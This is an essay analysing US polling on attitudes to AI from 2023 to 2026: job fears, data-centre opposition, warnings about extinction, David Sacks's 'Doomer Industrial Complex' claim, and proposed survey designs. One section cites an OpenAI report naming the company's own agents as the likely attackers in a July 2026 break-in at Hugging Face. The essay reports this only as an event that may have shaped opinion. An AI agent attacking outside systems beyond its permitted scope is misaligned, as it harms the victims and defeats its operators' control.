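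Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in late August 2025, and Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the rise to reports of suicides linked to chatbots. But searches for "AI suicide" had also jumped in April 2023, after a man's death in Belgium, and in October 2024, after the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer in Florida, without a comparable rise in searches for "AI regulation". Reports of a suicide were therefore not enough by themselves, and something else must have been different in August 2025, perhaps the amount of coverage.

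Google Trends scales every line to the highest point on the chart instead of publishing the number of searches, so a rare phrase looks flat beside a common one even if searches for it have doubled. People who fear extinction may type "will AI kill us" or ask a chatbot instead of searching for the phrases on the charts. Journalists and students search too, and a search doesn't show what the person concluded. The charts also end before the superintelligence statement and the incidents of 2026.

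### What else could have changed people's minds

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the two letters followed in spring 2023. Pew's yearly surveys can't separate the effects of these three events, because all of them happened around the time of the 14-point jump. The monthly answers collected by Rethink Priorities barely changed between April and June 2023, which suggests that the extinction statement added little in its first days. That leaves ChatGPT, the pause letter and the news coverage of both as the more likely causes of the jump.

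Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026, while the share who felt angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at 46%, but it rose by 11 points among Republicans and fell by 12 among Democrats. A change of government seems a likelier explanation for these opposite shifts than chatbots or warnings about extinction.

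Using AI, on its own, would probably have improved people's opinion of it. In summer 2026, 29% of heavy users expected AI to affect the United States negatively, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. But people who like AI use it more, so the gap may be weak evidence of how using it changes their opinion. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI, and people may resent a tool that their boss makes them use.

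Fear for jobs fits the timing better. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The rise was steepest among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, and their general concern also grew the most. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of U.S. workers worry technology could make their job obsolete, up 7 points in a year, and the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a similar rise, from 21% to 30%.

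YouGov, unlike Gallup and Quinnipiac, found almost no rise in concern. The share of workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI was 35% in July 2023 and 36% in its 2026 poll. Different question wording may explain why the polls disagree, but a rise that depends on the wording is less certain than the Gallup and Quinnipiac figures suggest.

People who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Fear for jobs may have made people distrust AI in general, or people who already disliked AI may expect the worst from it in every area. Warnings may also have caused some of the fear for jobs. Amodei, one of the people who have warned about extinction, also predicted an "unusually painful" disruption of the job market.

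Data centres are a separate grievance. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while the same people's expectations of AI hardly changed, so the survey could detect a real change of opinion within four months. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) puts opposition at seven in ten. In the Quinnipiac poll, people's main objections were electricity costs, water use and noise, which they could hold without having heard of superintelligence.

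### The break-in at Hugging Face, the September warnings and *The AI Doc*

The incidents of 2026 can't explain changes in opinion that pollsters had already found by June. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July and says that the company identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. Pew finished interviewing on 28 June and Annenberg on 19 July. Both surveys measured opinion before most people could have known what had happened, so repeating their questions would help show how the incident affected opinion.

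The closest thing to a before-and-after poll covers the September warnings instead. Reuters and Ipsos asked in August, and again in a poll ending on 20 September, whether AI was having a negative effect on society. Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's essay came between the two polls. The share who thought so rose from 36% to 39%, the highest since March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll questioned 1,277 people. If the August poll was about the same size, chance alone could produce a 3-point change.

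Few earlier warnings are likely to have reached so many people. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Some were probably exaggerating, but even half that share would be a very large audience. Yet opinion of AI's effect on society hardly moved. The news may instead have led people to want a slowdown, which 55% thought would be a good thing, but the report gives no earlier figure for comparison.

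The break-in may have changed what people fear about AI more than how much they fear it. In spring 2026, YouGov found that more Americans were very concerned about AI replacing jobs (45%) than about it helping criminals (39%). In October, more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) than of it eliminating many jobs (65%), according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The reversed order is only weak evidence of a shift, because hacking is not the same as crime and the polls used different answer scales. In the October poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction, the smallest share for any risk reported.

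Sixty-four percent of Americans now think AI is moving too quickly, and about eight in ten think it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Without earlier figures for comparison, nobody can tell whether the events of July or September affected either result.

The effect of a single warning is hard to detect in national polls. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the danger of superhuman AI, had 5.8 million views on YouTube when The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on it. If each view came from a different American adult, and one in five of them became worried about extinction as a result, that would be about 1.2 million people. Even this large effect would raise the national share of adults who are worried by only about 0.4 percentage points. A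 pollster would need more than 100,000 people in each of two polls to distinguish that rise from chance. National polls can therefore rule out a large effect on the whole country, but they can't rule out a valuable effect on a film's audience.

### Was the distrust manufactured?

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed in November 2025 that distrust of AI wasn't organic. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups that he said a few rich donors had paid to frighten the public (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion to donors including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

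Sacks is right that a small circle of donors paid for much of the campaigning. But Weiss-Blatt's total covers efforts to study and reduce existential risk, including technical research. Only part of the billion can have been spent on persuading the public, because the donors concentrated on elite institutions for years.

Fear of extinction was about as common in spring 2026 as in April 2023, while fear for jobs and anger about data centres grew. If these groups had manufactured the distrust, fear of extinction should have risen most, since that is the danger they mainly warn about. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (the movement many of these donors belong to), made a similar argument, telling Roytburg that most people's fears about AI "are not the ones the billionaires talk about".

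A defender of Sacks could reply that warnings about extinction make people suspicious of AI in general, and there is some evidence for this. In one of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made readers more likely to think that AI could cause immediate harm. The campaigners' recent work with creators also coincides with the rise in concern among adults under 30, who watch a lot of online video. But Pew found that this group's concern had already risen by 8 points between 2024 and 2025, the year the Future of Life Institute set up its digital media programme, and young people had their own reasons to worry about work.

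The comparison with China is weak evidence. Besides their exposure to American charities, the two countries differ in news media, economic growth and trust in government, all of which could affect what people expect from AI. America also isn't unusual in its doubts. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, which included France, Germany and Poland, only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. This doesn't refute Sacks, because campaigns cross borders online, but he would need to show that distrust is greater where the groups spent more.

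Sacks also has an interest in the answer, because he favours light regulation and has since launched his own AI super PAC. If the public's distrust is artificial, politicians have less reason to act on it. The campaigners have the opposite interest, because they want to tell politicians that the public already agrees with the campaigns and tell donors that their money had an effect.

### How to separate the causes

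A better study would begin before the next big warning or incident and survey the same people every month. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,241 people twice, and comparing each person's two answers reduced the margin of error for expectations of AI from 4.8 points to 3.7, about as much as adding 70% more people would have. The monthly survey would have separate questions on general concern, extinction, regulation and salience, with the same wording each time. Researchers would spread the interviews over every day of the month, so that an unexpected incident would divide that round into people who answered before it and people who answered after.

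Comparing dates would still not separate the effect of an incident from the effect of the warnings that follow it. Amodei cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for his September essay, so many people learned of the incident and the warning together. Researchers could randomly split respondents into four equal groups that read a plain news report of an incident, an expert's warning that doesn't mention it, both, or neither. They could then measure what the warning adds for people who already know about the incident. They would have to choose an incident that few respondents had heard of.

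To measure a film's effect, researchers could offer free tickets to a random half of a large sample and question everyone a month later in a survey that seemed unrelated. If half the people offered tickets went, and the film changed the minds of 10 in every 100 viewers, the two groups would differ by 5 percentage points. Detecting that reliably would take about 1,570 people in each group. The comparison would have to include everyone offered a ticket, whether or not they went, because people who use a free ticket to a film about AI are probably more worried about AI to begin with.

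Testing Sacks's claim would require the campaigners to publish what they spent, where and when, and to choose at random which areas received their advertisements first. If distrust then rose faster in those areas, Sacks would have the evidence he lacks, and the campaigners would know what effect their advertisements had.
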